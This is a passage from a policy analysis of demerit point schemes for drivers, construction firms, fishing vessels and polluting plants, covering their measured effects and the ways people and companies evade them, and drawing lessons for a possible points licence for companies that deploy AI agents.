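Accidents involving such offences fell by about 14%, injuries by 15% and deaths by 16%. Accidents with other causes, such as a breakdown or a driver's sudden illness, didn't fall. Suspensions affected less than 1% of licences, so they can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the scheme deterred drivers, although the data cover only offences that ended in an accident.

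The 2018 paper is less convincing on duration. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues write that the effect didn't fade for at least two years, because they found a similar effect whether they used one or two years of data on each side of the launch. But their method measures the change on the launch date, so adding a second year of data doesn't directly measure the effect in that year. The published version, *Penalty-point system, deterrence and road safety* (2021), adds a better method for measuring duration. It found that deterrence grew over time and that the falls in accidents, injuries and deaths persisted. Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues put the net benefit at more than €946 million a year over the first three years.

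Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues also found that the effect grew. They compared Spain with a "synthetic Spain", a mix of countries without points, weighted to match Spain's death rate before 2006. Belgium made up 73% of the mix. By the end of 2007, Spain's death rate was 14.7% lower than synthetic Spain's, and in 2008 and 2009 it was about 30% lower. For 2010 they report a reduction of about 40%, but they divide the 2.2 deaths avoided per 100,000 people by the actual rate of 5.3. Dividing by the 7.5 expected without points gives a reduction of 29%.

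Points probably don't deserve all the credit for this growth. In December 2007 Spain criminalised some serious traffic offences, and Martínez-Gabaldón and colleagues say they can't separate the effects of the two reforms. The weights also reflect conditions before 2006, so a recession that hit Spain harder than Belgium could look like an effect of points. According to Spain's Subdirectorate of Investigation and Analysis (2017), road deaths fell by 7% in 2007 and 19% in 2008, the first year of both the new criminal law and the recession.

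Some drivers may not have responded to points at all. Pulido, Molist and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of the Penalty Point System on road traffic accident mortality*, report that points had no effect on deaths among Spanish men of high socioeconomic status. This result is a problem for one of the main arguments for points, which is that they burden rich and poor equally, unlike fines.

Spain kept adding to its points scheme. Murcia Today reported that on the scheme's twentieth anniversary, in July 2026, the country's traffic director, Pere Navarro, called it "a catalyst that launched a new era in road safety". If he is right, the lasting improvement came from a long programme that began with points.

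### Does the effect fade because enforcement does?

Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño blame the fading on a lack of enforcement, but they had no measure of enforcement to test this. SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, also says in *How effective are demerit point systems and progressive penalty systems* that the effect will be short-lived if detection is unlikely or becomes less likely. But SWOV gives the same figures of 15 to 20% and a year and a half, so it seems to rely on the same meta-analysis. Evidence for the explanation therefore has to come from individual places.

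In Al Ain, in the United Arab Emirates, average speeds on three main roads that nobody monitored showed no statistically significant change after the country introduced demerit points. From March 2008, a driver who collected 24 points in a year lost her licence for six months and her car for one month. *Evaluating impact of demerit points system on speeding behavior of drivers* (Mehmood, 2010) compares speeds three months before and three months after the change. On a road with a 60 km/h limit, the average was 82.3 km/h before and 82.0 after. On the other two roads, it rose by less than 1 km/h.

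None of the three roads had speed cameras or regular patrols. A man who commuted through the city told The National, an Emirati newspaper, that there were so few cameras and patrols that "I know I can get away with it". The study shows that points failed on these roads, and poor monitoring is a likely reason. It doesn't prove that, because Mehmood had no comparison road with cameras and observed each road for only an hour and a half at a time.

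Portugal's authorities caught many offenders but were slow to give them points. In the points system's first 18 months, only about 18,000 of 670,000 serious offenders received any, and just 24 drivers lost their licences, according to The Portugal News' *Pointless system*. The road safety authority said a standard case took three years on average from the first appeal to the final ruling, so most offences from those 18 months couldn't have led to points yet, and the final share must have been higher. Road deaths rose by 12.5% in 2017, but a single year's rise doesn't show that the delays caused it.

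Detection probability counts only the breaches that lead to points, so a country can record almost every offence and still have a low detection probability if cases stall before points are issued.

Hong Kong introduced points in 1984 and raised the points for running a red light more than twenty years later. In the studies that Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño list, the increase deterred drivers from running red lights. Accidents caused by red-light running fell by 23% and casualties by 29%. This counts against the idea that points work only while the whole scheme is new. But the data end in 2007, so they can't show whether the improvement lasted.

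The most direct test comes from the Czech Republic, where Montag obtained monthly police records. The hours that traffic police spent on enforcement fell by about 22% during 2006 and 2007, and their use of speed guns fell even faster. They also searched more people and vehicles and found more stolen cars, which suggests that some of their time went to other police work. Radio Prague's *Politicians concede defeat in making Czech roads safer* reported that the traffic police had ordered plastic officers to stand beside the road because they were so short of staff.

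But enforcement declined gradually over two years, while most of the reduction in deaths had disappeared by the autumn of 2006. Montag concludes that the decline in enforcement can hardly explain such a quick rebound, although it may help explain why there was no effect later.

Steady enforcement may have helped the effect last in Spain, where traffic officers stayed at around 7% of the police force from 2004 to 2008. But steady enforcement can't explain why deaths fell in the first place, and when Rebollo-Sanz and colleagues controlled for patrols and cameras, their results hardly changed.

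### Publicity and the true odds

Publicity could explain a sudden improvement that soon disappears. Spain's government spent the first half of 2006 advertising the scheme, and posted a letter about it to some 14 million drivers. In Italy, where the press also covered the reform heavily, Benedettini and Nicita found that drivers had begun to change before points started. Seven of the nine studies in the 2012 meta-analysis that found effects lasting more than a year came from Spain and Italy. Heavy publicity is therefore associated with longer effects, although these could equally have occurred because the governments took road safety more seriously in other ways.

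Google searches for the points licence in Spain peaked around the launch and then dropped, but the fall in accidents persisted. This suggests that publicity wasn't the whole explanation. Searches are a rough measure of attention, since people may stop looking something up because they now understand it.

Montag suggests another explanation, that Czech drivers overestimated how much the law would change the punishment they really faced. Politicians and the press had argued about the law for months, so drivers expected strict enforcement, but then they found that the police rarely stopped anyone.

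This can happen quickly. Suppose a driver thinks the police catch either 10% or 1% of speeding trips and considers both equally likely, so she puts her risk at 5.5% per trip. She then speeds on 20 trips, about a month of driving to work, and nobody stops her. The chance of this is 12% if the police catch 10% of speeding trips and 82% if they catch 1%. She should now think the lower rate far more likely, which reduces her estimate to about 2.2%. The penalty she expects per trip has fallen by more than half, even though enforcement hasn't changed.

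A driver who always obeys the limit would learn more slowly, because she could rely only on what she saw other drivers do or heard about them. This could be why the effect fades over months rather than days.

Learning fits the cases better than the other explanations. In Al Ain, drivers already knew that nobody was watching, so they had no false fear to lose, and there was no initial improvement. Czech drivers seem to have feared a crackdown that never came. In Spain, drivers may have found that enforcement was about as strict as they had expected. Learning could also explain why the effect in Denmark faded after two years, but without figures on Danish policing, nobody can rule out a decline in enforcement.

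The evidence is indirect, because none of these studies tracked what drivers believed about their chance of getting caught. Montag offers the explanation only as plausible. The three explanations can also all be true at once, since publicity makes drivers more afraid of getting caught, experience corrects that fear, and less policing lowers the actual chance of getting caught, which drivers eventually discover.

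### What would be different for organisations

A company would probably learn its odds of being caught faster than a driver would. The vending company's agent in the earlier example commits about 100 breaches in three years, so after one year the company could find about 33 in its logs, if they are good enough. If the regulator caught one breach in ten, the chance that all 33 would go undetected is about 3%. A company with no points by then could be fairly sure that the regulator was catching fewer than one in ten. It could also learn from its lawyers and trade association how other deployers had fared.

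A regulator of deployers therefore couldn't count on a launch effect like the Czech one, in which fear takes the place of enforcement for a few months. It would need audits and reporting systems in place before it issues the first points. This argument has a gap, because many companies don't know how often their agents break a rule. They might stay worried for longer, but they would also find it harder to improve.

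The gradual shift of Czech police to other work has a closer parallel in AI regulation. As roads become safer, other uses of police time become more attractive. After a year with few incidents, an AI regulator would likewise see more reason to use its inspectors elsewhere, and could move them to a more urgent problem without anyone deciding to weaken the scheme.

Delays could be worse for companies that deploy AI agents than for drivers in Portugal, because a company has more money for appeals and an agent's breach is harder to prove than a traffic offence caught on camera. If points expired as they do in New South Wales and a case took three years, the regulator would be adding up old breaches by agents that the deployer might have replaced.

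The Danish finding on types of offence adds to the earlier worry about a tariff for missing logs and late reports, because deployers might improve only on those. The tariff for drivers covers most of the ways they kill people, but nobody has a comparable list for AI agents. The Spanish results are more encouraging, because offences that carried more points fell further. A regulator that knew which breaches were most dangerous could therefore direct deployers' attention to them by assigning them more points.

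Spanish drivers told Montoro González and colleagues that their biggest worry about losing their licence was losing mobility. A company that runs all its customer service on agents would have a similar fear, but a firm that uses agents only for minor work would not.

The 10 to 20 per cent figure has no obvious meaning for deployers. It is an average over millions of people doing much the same thing, and its most reliable part rests on counts of deaths, which are hard to hide. Montag rejected Czech injury figures because tougher penalties gave drivers a reason not to call the police. In 2006 the police recorded 14.6% fewer road injuries than the year before, while the health service's figure rose slightly. Most incidents with AI agents would, like those injuries, be easier to hide than deaths, so a fall in reported incidents after a points scheme began could mean that deployers were taking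 more care or reporting less.

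## Have points schemes changed how companies behave?

Singapore gives demerit points to construction and manufacturing companies, and the European Union requires its member countries to give them to fishing vessels. Both schemes are closer to a licence for AI deployers than driving licences are, because the points holder is usually a business. But nobody seems to have measured the effect of either scheme as carefully as economists measured the effect of Spain's points scheme for drivers. The strongest evidence that escalating penalties change what companies do comes from US air pollution regulation, which doesn't use points.

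### How a builder in Singapore loses the right to hire

Singapore's Ministry of Manpower gives companies points for breaches of workplace safety law, according to this tariff:

| What happens | Points |
|---|---|
| Composition fine, which settles an offence without a trial | 1 |
| Partial stop-work order, which halts some of the work on a site | 5 |
| Full stop-work order | 10 |
| Prosecution over a dangerous occurrence, or an accident that killed one person or caused major injuries | 25 |
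| Prosecution over an accident that killed more than one person | 50 |

Singapore's Ministry of Manpower adds up the points from all of a company's sites, and each point counts for 18 months. A company with 25 points can't hire new migrant workers for three months. The ban rises to six months at 50 points, a year at 75 and two years at 100. At 125 points, the company also can't renew the permits of the migrant workers it already employs. Singapore's construction industry has long relied on migrant labour, so a ban makes it hard to staff a new project, though existing projects can continue. Points can also disqualify a company from bidding for public construction contracts, according to the ministry's *Written Answer to PQ on Studies into sectors with high injury rates* (2026).

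Suppose a builder has three sites. In January 2025, an inspector finds four breaches at the first site and issues four composition fines, for four points. In September, the second site gets three fines and a partial stop-work order, for another eight. In May 2026, the third site gets three fines and a full stop-work order, for 13 more. The builder now has 25 points and can't hire new migrant workers for three months. As with the driver in New South Wales, nobody was hurt. If the last inspection had come in August 2026, the first four points would have expired and the builder would have had 21.

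Minor breaches matter less once a builder is prosecuted over a worker's death. A builder that already has 24 points goes up to 49 and gets a three-month ban, the same as a builder with a clean record would get for the same death. The length of a ban depends on bands 25 points wide, and a prosecution adds 25 or 50 points, so minor breaches can lengthen a ban only if they add up to at least 25 points by themselves.

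Few companies seem to reach the 25 points that trigger a three-month ban. The Ministry of Manpower's *List of companies with demerit points* (2026) named 858 companies on 27 October. Most had one or two points, about fifty had ten or more, and only five had 25 or more. The list showed no ban in force against any of the five, probably because a ban ends long before the points behind it expire. Three had exactly 25 points, the total from a single prosecution, and a fourth had 26, the total from a prosecution and one fine. Stop-work orders and fines could add up to the same totals, but companies seem to reach the threshold mostly through one serious accident.

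If so, the scheme works mainly as an extra penalty for serious accidents. Only two companies had between 20 and 24 points. This could be because companies become careful as they approach 25, as the economic models predict, but it could also be because inspectors rarely find enough minor breaches to bring anyone that far.

Singapore's rules for scaffolding contractors now work more like those for driving licences. Since 2025, a licensed contractor that collects five composition fines for breaches in scaffold work or working at height loses its licence for three months. The penalty stops the activity that caused the breaches, and minor breaches are enough to trigger it.

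### Twenty-six years of tightening

The scheme was far more lenient when it began in April 2000. Under the Ministry of Manpower's *Debarment Scheme for Contractors with Bad Safety Record*, a contractor that collected more than 30 points in 12 months got a warning letter. It lost the right to hire only if it then collected more than 24 further points in the next 12 months. It could appeal to a board that included the contractors' trade association. The first five composition fines at each inspection carried no points, so the builder in the example would have had 15 points, about half the number needed for a warning letter.

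In July 2015 a single-stage scheme replaced the two-stage one. Out-Law's *Tougher health and safety laws for Singapore construction* reported that bans would now cover the whole company instead of particular contracts, and that points would count for 18 months instead of 12. The Ministry of Manpower's *Workplace Safety and Health (WSH) Circular on Revised Demerit Points System* (2022) announced that from October 2022 every composition fine would bring a point, where previously only the fourth and later ones had. A prosecution over a major injury would bring 25 points instead of 18, enough for a ban by itself. The scheme was extended to manufacturing companies a year later.

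The 2015 and 2022 changes both made it easier for a company to be banned, which suggests that the ministry thought the scheme too weak. When deaths rose suddenly, the ministry acted outside the points scheme. From September 2022, it could ban companies from hiring for up to three months if it found serious safety failings after an accident, according to the Ministry of Manpower's *Heightened Safety Period Measures to Address Spate of Workplace Fatalities* (2022). Within months, it had banned 14 companies this way, nearly three times as many as had 25 points on the 2026 list.

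The Ministry of Manpower did much the same in June 2026, after seven workers died in four weeks. Its *Nationwide Voluntary Safety Time-Out Among Enhanced Workplace Safety Measures* (2026) raised the standard composition fine for a first offence from 2,000 to 3,000 Singapore dollars, lengthened the minimum stop-work order from five weeks to eight, and brought back three-month hiring bans for the worst cases.

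One reason may be that the ministry wanted a faster penalty in an emergency. A company gets points for an accident only when the ministry decides to prosecute, which can be long after the event. Counting from that decision does have an advantage over counting from the date of the accident, as the 2000 rules did, because a slow investigation can't use up the expiry period. Portugal's delays would have done less damage under such a rule.

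### Did fewer workers die?

Workplace deaths in Singapore fell from 73 in 2013 to 60 in 2014 and to 37 by 2021. They rose to 46 in 2022 and fell to 36 in 2023 (Mothership, 2024). HRD's *Workplace fatalities in Singapore jump in 2024* gives 43 for 2024, and MS News' *2 delivery riders among 36 workplace deaths in 2025* gives 36 for 2025, or 0.96 per 100,000 workers, the lowest rate on record. The rate was about 1.8 in 2014.

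No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the points on these figures. Doing so would be hard because the 2022 changes came within months of doubled composition fines, compulsory outside audits after serious accidents and the separate hiring bans. In June 2024 the maximum fine for many breaches rose from 20,000 to 50,000 Singapore dollars, and larger building sites had to install cameras. The Ministry of Manpower's *Record-low workplace fatality and major injury rates in 2025* credits unions, employers, safety campaigns and tougher enforcement, without mentioning points.

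A crude comparison between construction and other industries is possible because only construction companies could get points until October 2023. Construction accounted for 45% of workplace deaths in 2014, or about 27. In January 2025 the ministry said that the industry still accounted for almost half, which would be about 20 of the 43 deaths in 2024. Deaths in all other industries together fell from about 33 to about 23. Deaths fell by between a quarter and a third in both groups, so there is no sign that tightening the points scheme made construction improve faster than other industries. The comparison ignores changes in the number of workers, and it can't show what the scheme achieved between 2000 and 2014.

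The results in manufacturing are more promising, but points may not be the reason. The sector's rate of fatal and major injuries reached a record low in 2025, while the rate in transport and storage, which has no points scheme, rose from 18.4 to 23.8 per 100,000. But manufacturing's gains came largely from metalworking, where the Ministry of Manpower had been running extra inspections since 2024. The gains may not last either, since fatal and major injuries in metalworking rose to 28 in the first half of 2026, from 18 a year earlier, according to the ministry's *Workplace major injury rate reaches all-time low in 1H 2026*.

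Evidence from individual building sites is less encouraging. The Ministry of Manpower's *Oral Answer to PQ on Construction Fatalities in Second Half of 2024* (2025) reports that workers died at 14 sites in the second half of 2024. None of these sites had previously had a stop-work order, though some of the companies may have had points from other sites. The ministry carried out more than 3,000 construction inspections that year. After the deaths, inspectors ordered work to stop at nine of the 14 sites because safety management was so poor.

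Small jobs such as renovations accounted for 70% of construction's fatal and major injuries in the first half of 2026, and the ministry is looking for better ways to deter unsafe work by the contractors who do them. These jobs are short and scattered, so inspectors probably see few of them. A small contractor that isn't growing may also care little about a three-month ban on new hires.

### Points for fishing vessels

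EU countries have had to give points for serious breaches of fishing rules since 1 January 2012. According to the European Commission's *Infringements and sanctions*, the points go to both the holder of the vessel's fishing licence and its captain. The licence holder therefore can't avoid points by blaming the captain, and a captain who follows illegal orders risks points too.

A vessel that collects too many points within three years has its licence suspended for at least two months. The second suspension lasts four months, the third eight and the fourth twelve. If the vessel reaches the limit again, the country must withdraw the licence permanently. The rising penalties remove a weakness of the three-strikes example, since a vessel that returns from suspension faces a harsher penalty next time.

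A licence loses all its points after three years without a serious infringement, similar to the clean-period rules for French, Italian and Spanish drivers. If the owner sells the vessel, the points pass to the buyer. A careful buyer will pay less for a vessel that is close to suspension, so the seller still bears part of the cost.

*Point system for serious infringements*, the version of the rules that the UK kept in its own law, caps the points a licence holder can get from one inspection at 12, however many infringements inspectors find, which limits how much a single bad trip can affect the holder's record.

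### Four ways of applying one law

The European Court of Auditors' *EU fisheries controls* (2017) examined how Spain, France, Italy and Scotland enforced these rules between 2013 and 2015. All four had the same legal duty to give points, but only Italy had a system that the auditors thought worked well.

| | Use of points | Inspections per vessel | Inspections that found an infringement | Vessels with more than five infringements |
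|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | In place | 1.5 | 20% | 72 (0.6%) |
| Spain | 49 cases | 2.5 | 20% | 25 (0.3%) |
| Scotland | 7 cases | 8.4 | 30% | 169 (8%) |
| France | None | 5.7 | 4% | 43 (0.6%) |

Spain held back from using points because it worried about the social and economic effects of taking fishing licences away. In Scotland, a vessel got points only if a court convicted someone, not if the authorities dealt with the same offence through an administrative fine or a warning letter. France had no clear national rules on who was responsible for giving points. An owner could therefore commit the same serious infringement in two countries, or in two regions of one country, and get points in only one of them.

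The auditors blamed Scotland's many repeat offenders on weak sanctions. Its authorities rarely imposed fines and mostly sent advice and warnings, even for catching fish after a fishery had closed. This explanation is plausible, but the figures exaggerate the difference because more inspections find more infringements, and Scottish vessels had more than three times as many inspections as Spanish ones. Scottish inspectors found infringements about 2.6 times per vessel. If those had been distributed across the fleet at random, about 5% of vessels would still have had more than five. So roughly half of Scotland's 8% may reflect how often its inspectors found something. The 30% rate is better evidence for the auditors' view, although inspectors who choose their targets well will also find more infringements.

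Spain hardly used points but had the smallest share of repeat offenders, which weakens the case for crediting points. The auditors suggest that Spain's fines explain this. Spain could double a fine if a master repeated an infringement within eighteen months, or committed any infringement within three years of the last one, and it consistently tied fines to what the offender had gained. It also suspended licences for the worst infringements without using points. These measures are a kind of dynamic enforcement that needs no running total or threshold.

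Italy's working points system doesn't prove much either. Its share of repeat offenders was about the same as in France, which had no points, and the French figures are incomplete. Most of Italy's repeat breaches also concerned vessel marking and crew rules, which aren't part of EU fisheries policy. The audit shows how unevenly countries applied the points, but not how points affect fishing.

Ireland's scheme took effect even later, on 21 January 2021, nine years after the deadline (SFPA, *Points System for Serious Infringements*). The SFPA, Ireland's sea-fisheries regulator, reports suspected infringements to a panel of three lawyers, which decides whether points should apply. Licence holders can appeal to a separate officer. During the revision of the EU rules, ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complained that some countries still had no points system and that in others a serious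 infringement didn't reliably lead to points.

The revised rules are meant to leave countries less choice. They fix the number of points for each serious infringement and specify which infringements are always serious and which are serious only if they meet set criteria. From 2026, each country must also report annually how many inspections it made and how many violations it found. This should show which countries rarely inspect. To find countries that inspect but don't penalise, as happened in Scotland, the Commission would also need to know how many points each country gave.

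### High priority violators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces air pollution law with something close to Harrington's scheme of lenient and strict groups. It classes each plant as in compliance, a regular violator or a high priority violator. High priority violators are plants with especially serious or repeated violations, and they face more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs.

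Blundell and colleagues describe an oil refinery in Texas that entered this status in 2011, after somebody closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up and a pipeline leaked benzene. The next year the refinery had a small release of a kind it had had before the leak, but this time the regulator doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The higher fines and closer scrutiny continued until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment. It left the status in 2013.

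The same pattern appears in records of about 108,000 plants from 2007 to 2013:

| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

High priority violators invest more than three times as often as regular violators. The penalties may be pushing them to invest, or their problems may be worse and need bigger repairs. Comparing the two groups can't show which explanation is right, so Blundell and colleagues built a model of how plants decide whether to invest.

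They first used the records to estimate how likely the regulator is to inspect, fine or reclassify a plant, given the plant's history, industry and region. They then assumed that each quarter, every plant with an unresolved violation either pays for an investment that will probably restore it to compliance, or waits and faces more inspections and fines. Next, they searched for the investment costs that would make plants in the model invest about as often as real plants did. Using those costs, they could change the regulator's rules in the model and calculate how the plants would respond.

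The status was itself a penalty. In the simpler version of the model, which gives all plants the same costs, being a high priority violator was as bad for a plant as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, which is more than the average fine that such plants paid. Blundell and colleagues suggest that the status harms a plant's reputation and its relations with its neighbours. For part of the period, the EPA also kept a watch list of plants that were slow to resolve their violations, and journalists obtained and published the names. Singapore's public list of companies with points may have a similar effect.

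The main result in the published version of Blundell and colleagues' study is that pollution damage would rise by 164% if all violators paid the same fines, whatever their status, and total fines did not change. Preventing that rise in damage under flat fines would require total fines to increase by 519%, to more than six times their actual level. Flat fines are inefficient in the model because repairs cost some plants more than others. A plant with cheap repairs will make them even when fines are low, so charging it more gains little. Escalation reserves the large fines for plants that put off repairs. In an earlier version of the study, making fines escalate faster would have changed pollution very little, so most of the benefit came from having some escalation at all.

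These large effects come from a simulation, and the EPA never actually abolished escalation. The model assumes that plant managers know the regulator's habits and plan ahead. If they respond to escalation as weakly as the students in Cason and Gangadharan's experiment did, the true gain is smaller. The records also capture large investments better than small operational improvements.

The setting is also unusually favourable. Inspectors visited even compliant plants about once every three years on average, and a plant can't move or replace its chimneys overnight. The EPA also doesn't run a points licence. A plant doesn't lose its permit when violations reach a set number, and some serious violations make it a high priority violator immediately. The study therefore supports harsher treatment of companies with bad records, but it provides little evidence about a fixed threshold or suspension.

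Blundell and colleagues offer some evidence that a company's record predicts its later breaches. They kept a running total of each plant's violations, reducing the weight of older ones by 10% every quarter, much like points that fade gradually instead of expiring on a set date. Even among plants with the same status, those with higher totals were more likely to have new violations. Part of this link is circular, because plants with higher totals also had more inspections.

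### Borrowing from these schemes

Under the EPA's rule, a high priority violator has to resolve all its violations before it can leave that status, whereas a builder in Singapore only has to wait for its points to expire. The EPA's rule seems better suited to AI agents, because whether a fault had been fixed would matter more to a regulator of deployers than how long ago it occurred. A deployer could keep its points until an outside auditor confirmed the repair, which would also reduce the incentive to wait out a suspension without changing anything. But repairs to an agent would be harder to confirm than repairs to a pipe. Inspectors can usually tell whether a pipe still leaks, while an agent that passes a test may fail again on a slightly different task.

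None of these penalties can have much effect without inspection. Singapore's points didn't reveal the nine sites with dangerously poor management, and the model shows large gains on the assumption that inspectors visit regularly. A regulator of deployers would have to inspect companies with and without points, or the companies with the worst records would simply be the ones it had happened to inspect. It would check logs and controls instead of scaffolding, which could make each visit cheaper but would work only if the logs were complete.

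The fisheries scheme shows the risk of letting national authorities give the points. If the EU created a licence for deployers and left national authorities to apply it, some would probably use it eagerly and others hardly at all, and companies would have a reason to base their agents where it was rarely used. A fixed tariff helps, but Scotland's authorities avoided giving points by choosing a warning instead of a prosecution. To prevent this, points would have to follow automatically from a proven breach, however the authority chose to deal with it.

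Severe penalties are harder to apply consistently. Spain was reluctant to give points because they could cost people their fishing licences and livelihoods. Singapore chose a hiring ban, which affects a company's operations without closing it and may be easier to impose. The equivalent for deployers would be a ban on adding new agents, the mildest of the possible suspensions. It would hurt a growing company but hardly affect one that already had all the agents it needed. It would also be easier to get round than a hiring ban, because a builder needs more workers to put up more buildings, while a deployer can often give more work to the agents it already has. The ban would therefore have to limit how much work the agents do, for example by capping the number of payments they make each month at the level before the suspension.

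## How do people and companies escape their points?

Drivers in New South Wales have escaped their points by paying other people to accept them, and US trucking companies have escaped bad safety records by registering again under a new name. In both cases the authorities had found the breaches but then lost track of who was responsible, so better detection alone wouldn't have helped.

### Points for sale in New South Wales

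When a speed camera identifies a car, the fine goes first to the car's registered owner. If somebody else was driving, the owner must name that person, who then receives the fine and the points. The rule exists for honest cases, such as a couple who share a car. But an owner can also falsely name someone who accepts the points for money, or who does not know they were named.

By July 2024, sellers on Facebook Marketplace were offering to deal with drivers' points for as little as 30 Australian dollars, Gramenz reports in *Crackdown on bad drivers paying to keep their licence*. One seller asked for a photo of the fine and further identification, and claimed to have helped "thousands" of people, many of them afraid of losing their jobs. Sellers exaggerate, and some of these advertisements may have been attempts to steal identities, but the official figures also suggest a large trade.

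Offenders can escape points by nominating someone who doesn't need a New South Wales licence as the driver. According to NSW Government's *Demerit point abusers to feel the full Force of the law*, "international drivers" received 125,000 penalties carrying 256,000 points between May 2022 and January 2024. As many as 40,000 of the people named were unknown to the Australian authorities, and their details may have come from the dark web. Even at one penalty each, 40,000 people would account for almost a third of the penalties. The government says that some nominees had never been to Australia, but it doesn't say how many. Others were Australian citizens or residents who took the points on a foreign licence and kept their Australian licence clean.

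One person collected more than 1,500 points, and two others collected more than 500 each. At the average of about two points per penalty, 1,500 points means more than 700 offences, so this person was probably accepting points for other drivers. Suspensions reach their maximum of five months at 20 points, so someone who already has 20 can accept more without further punishment.

In July 2024 the state set up the Demerit Point Integrity Taskforce, made up of its transport agency, its police and Revenue NSW, which collects fines. The taskforce would focus on drivers with 20 or more points, according to the NSW Government's *Demerit point scheme put under the spotlight by Taskforce*. There were about 350 of these drivers, or 0.005% of licence holders. Looking for high totals is a good way to find people who accept other drivers' points, but it easily misses the drivers who pay them to do so,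 because those drivers' records look clean.

The taskforce suspended the licences of more than 50 repeat offenders. It also arranged for the Australian Border Force to check whether a nominee could have been in the country at the time of the offence. The trade in points continued. *Facebook groups still illegally selling driver's licence demerit points* (Smy, 2025) described a group that opened in April 2025 and had 725 members about six weeks later. Its administrator quoted a price close to the amount of the fine.

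False nominations also make points less useful for finding dangerous drivers. The link between points and offence rates in Quebec would weaken if the worst drivers could pay careful people to take their points.

### What the 2026 bill would change

NSW Parliament's *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Demerit Point Integrity Taskforce) Bill 2026* (2026) would require anyone who nominates an overseas driver to give that driver's passport number. Service NSW's *Nominate someone else for a fine* shows that the state's nomination service already asks for the number, so the bill would make an existing request a legal duty. Officials would have 90 days to accept a nomination, reject it or ask for more information. They could reject it if it was false or didn't properly identify the nominee, or if the nominee disputed it. Falsely disputing a nomination would become an offence.

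The bill would also let the state move points back to the person who first received the fine, even after somebody has paid it. This power would apply only if the original recipient paid the fine without the nominee's consent, as when they used a stolen identity. A nominee who sold their name has presumably consented, so the state would have to catch that kind of false nomination when it was made, or prosecute it later.

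A driver facing suspension can appeal, then avoid the suspension by upgrading to a licence with a higher threshold while the court decides. Another clause of the bill would make the driver wait for the court's decision before getting a different licence. A points scheme that gave organisations new to agents a lower threshold would need a similar clause. Otherwise, deployers could avoid suspension by appealing until they no longer counted as new.

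According to the Legislation Review Committee's *Legislation Review Digest* (2026), the roads minister, Jenny Aitchison, introduced the bill in the lower house on 13 May 2026. The upper house did not pass it on 2 to 4 June, according to the list of passed bills in The House in Review's *In the House* (2026). Nor did it pass the bill on 23 to 25 June, before rising until August. If passed, the bill would not start until a date chosen by the government, because the agencies need to change their computer systems first.

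### Trucking companies that come back under a new name

A US trucking company needs a federal registration to carry goods between states. If it has a bad safety record, its owner can register what looks like a new company and keep using the same trucks. The industry calls such firms chameleon carriers. The regulator, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), doesn't run a points licence, but if it did, a company could escape its points the same way.

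The most useful figures come from *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. GAO searched the registration data for new applicants whose details matched those of an earlier company with a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. It found 759 in 2005 and 1,136 in 2010. Of such applicants, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants.

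These firms were only suspects, because proving each case would have taken an investigation and a legal process. A match can also be innocent, as when a son takes over his father's depot. The crash figures also don't adjust for miles driven. A firm that starts with a fleet and customers probably drives more miles in its first years than a real newcomer, so its trucks would crash more often even if they were equally safe. But a threefold difference is large, and the simplest explanation is that dangerous hauliers stayed dangerous after changing their names.

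At the time, FMCSA checked for false identities only among bus companies and household movers, which made up 2% of new applicants. It didn't check freight companies, which made up the other 98%. Even when it suspected a company, it had to collect evidence for both a state and a federal legal standard, because a 2010 decision had left it unclear which one applied. It couldn't stop a company from obtaining several registration numbers, and its maximum fines were low.

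FMCSA began testing GAO's matching method in June 2013 and extended it to all new applicants in February 2016, four years after the audit. Its new registration system, Motus, adds identity checks. These should make it harder to register under an invented name, but they do less to stop a haulier whose brother registers the new company under his own real identity.

### Fleeing and driving without a licence

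Some drivers avoid their points without anyone's help. A driver with ten points who hits a parked car has more reason to drive off than a driver with none, because she could lose her licence if she stays. A suspended driver can also ignore the suspension and keep driving.

Fleeing and unlicensed driving are both plausible side effects of a points scheme, but they are hard to measure. If the police never identify a driver who fled, nobody can look up how many points the driver had. Police mostly discover unlicensed driving when they stop someone, so recorded cases can rise just because they are checking more drivers.

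The gap between Czech police and health service injury figures in 2006 is indirect evidence that drivers were avoiding points, since it suggests that fewer people called the police after a crash. Some may have fled, but others probably settled privately. Heavily drunk drivers also faced a new threat of prison, which was a stronger reason to avoid the police than a few points.

A suspended deployer could also carry on illegally, and would be harder to spot than a suspended haulier. A truck has to use public roads, where an officer can stop it and check its registration. An agent that answers emails or places orders may look to outsiders like ordinary software or a member of staff. Employees might keep using agents through personal accounts without telling their managers. A deployer close to its threshold would also have a reason to hide incidents.

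### What escape would cost a deployer

Each of these methods has a likely equivalent among deployers. Since no such scheme exists, the right-hand column is a guess.

| Method | What it takes on the roads | What it might take a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Start again under a new name | Register a new company, insure the trucks again and change their markings | Form a subsidiary, open new accounts and copy the software |
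| Let someone else take the points | Find a willing nominee, or steal an identity | Pay a contractor to hold the licence and run the agents |
| Use a foreign identity | Nominate a driver with a foreign licence | Run the agents from a company abroad |
| Change who counts as the operator | Lease the truck to its driver | Rewrite the contract so that each customer operates the agent |

Starting again is much easier for most software firms than for hauliers. A haulier's trucks, depot and drivers are expensive to replace, and they leave traces that an investigator can match. An agent consists largely of instructions, code and access to a model, which a new company could copy in an afternoon. Moving the customers, bank accounts and connections to payment companies would take longer. The vending company from the earlier example would find it harder still, because it has machines and contracts in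 two hundred office buildings.

A deployer could also split itself up before it had any points. Suppose the regulator detects one in ten of the vending company's 100 breaches, at three points each. The company can expect 30 points, far above the threshold of 13. If detection is random, it has about a 97% chance of at least five detected breaches, which is enough for a suspension. If it instead divides the work equally among five subsidiaries, each can expect six points and has only about a 5% chance of reaching the threshold. There is roughly a one in four chance that at least one subsidiary will be suspended, and the others can then carry on.

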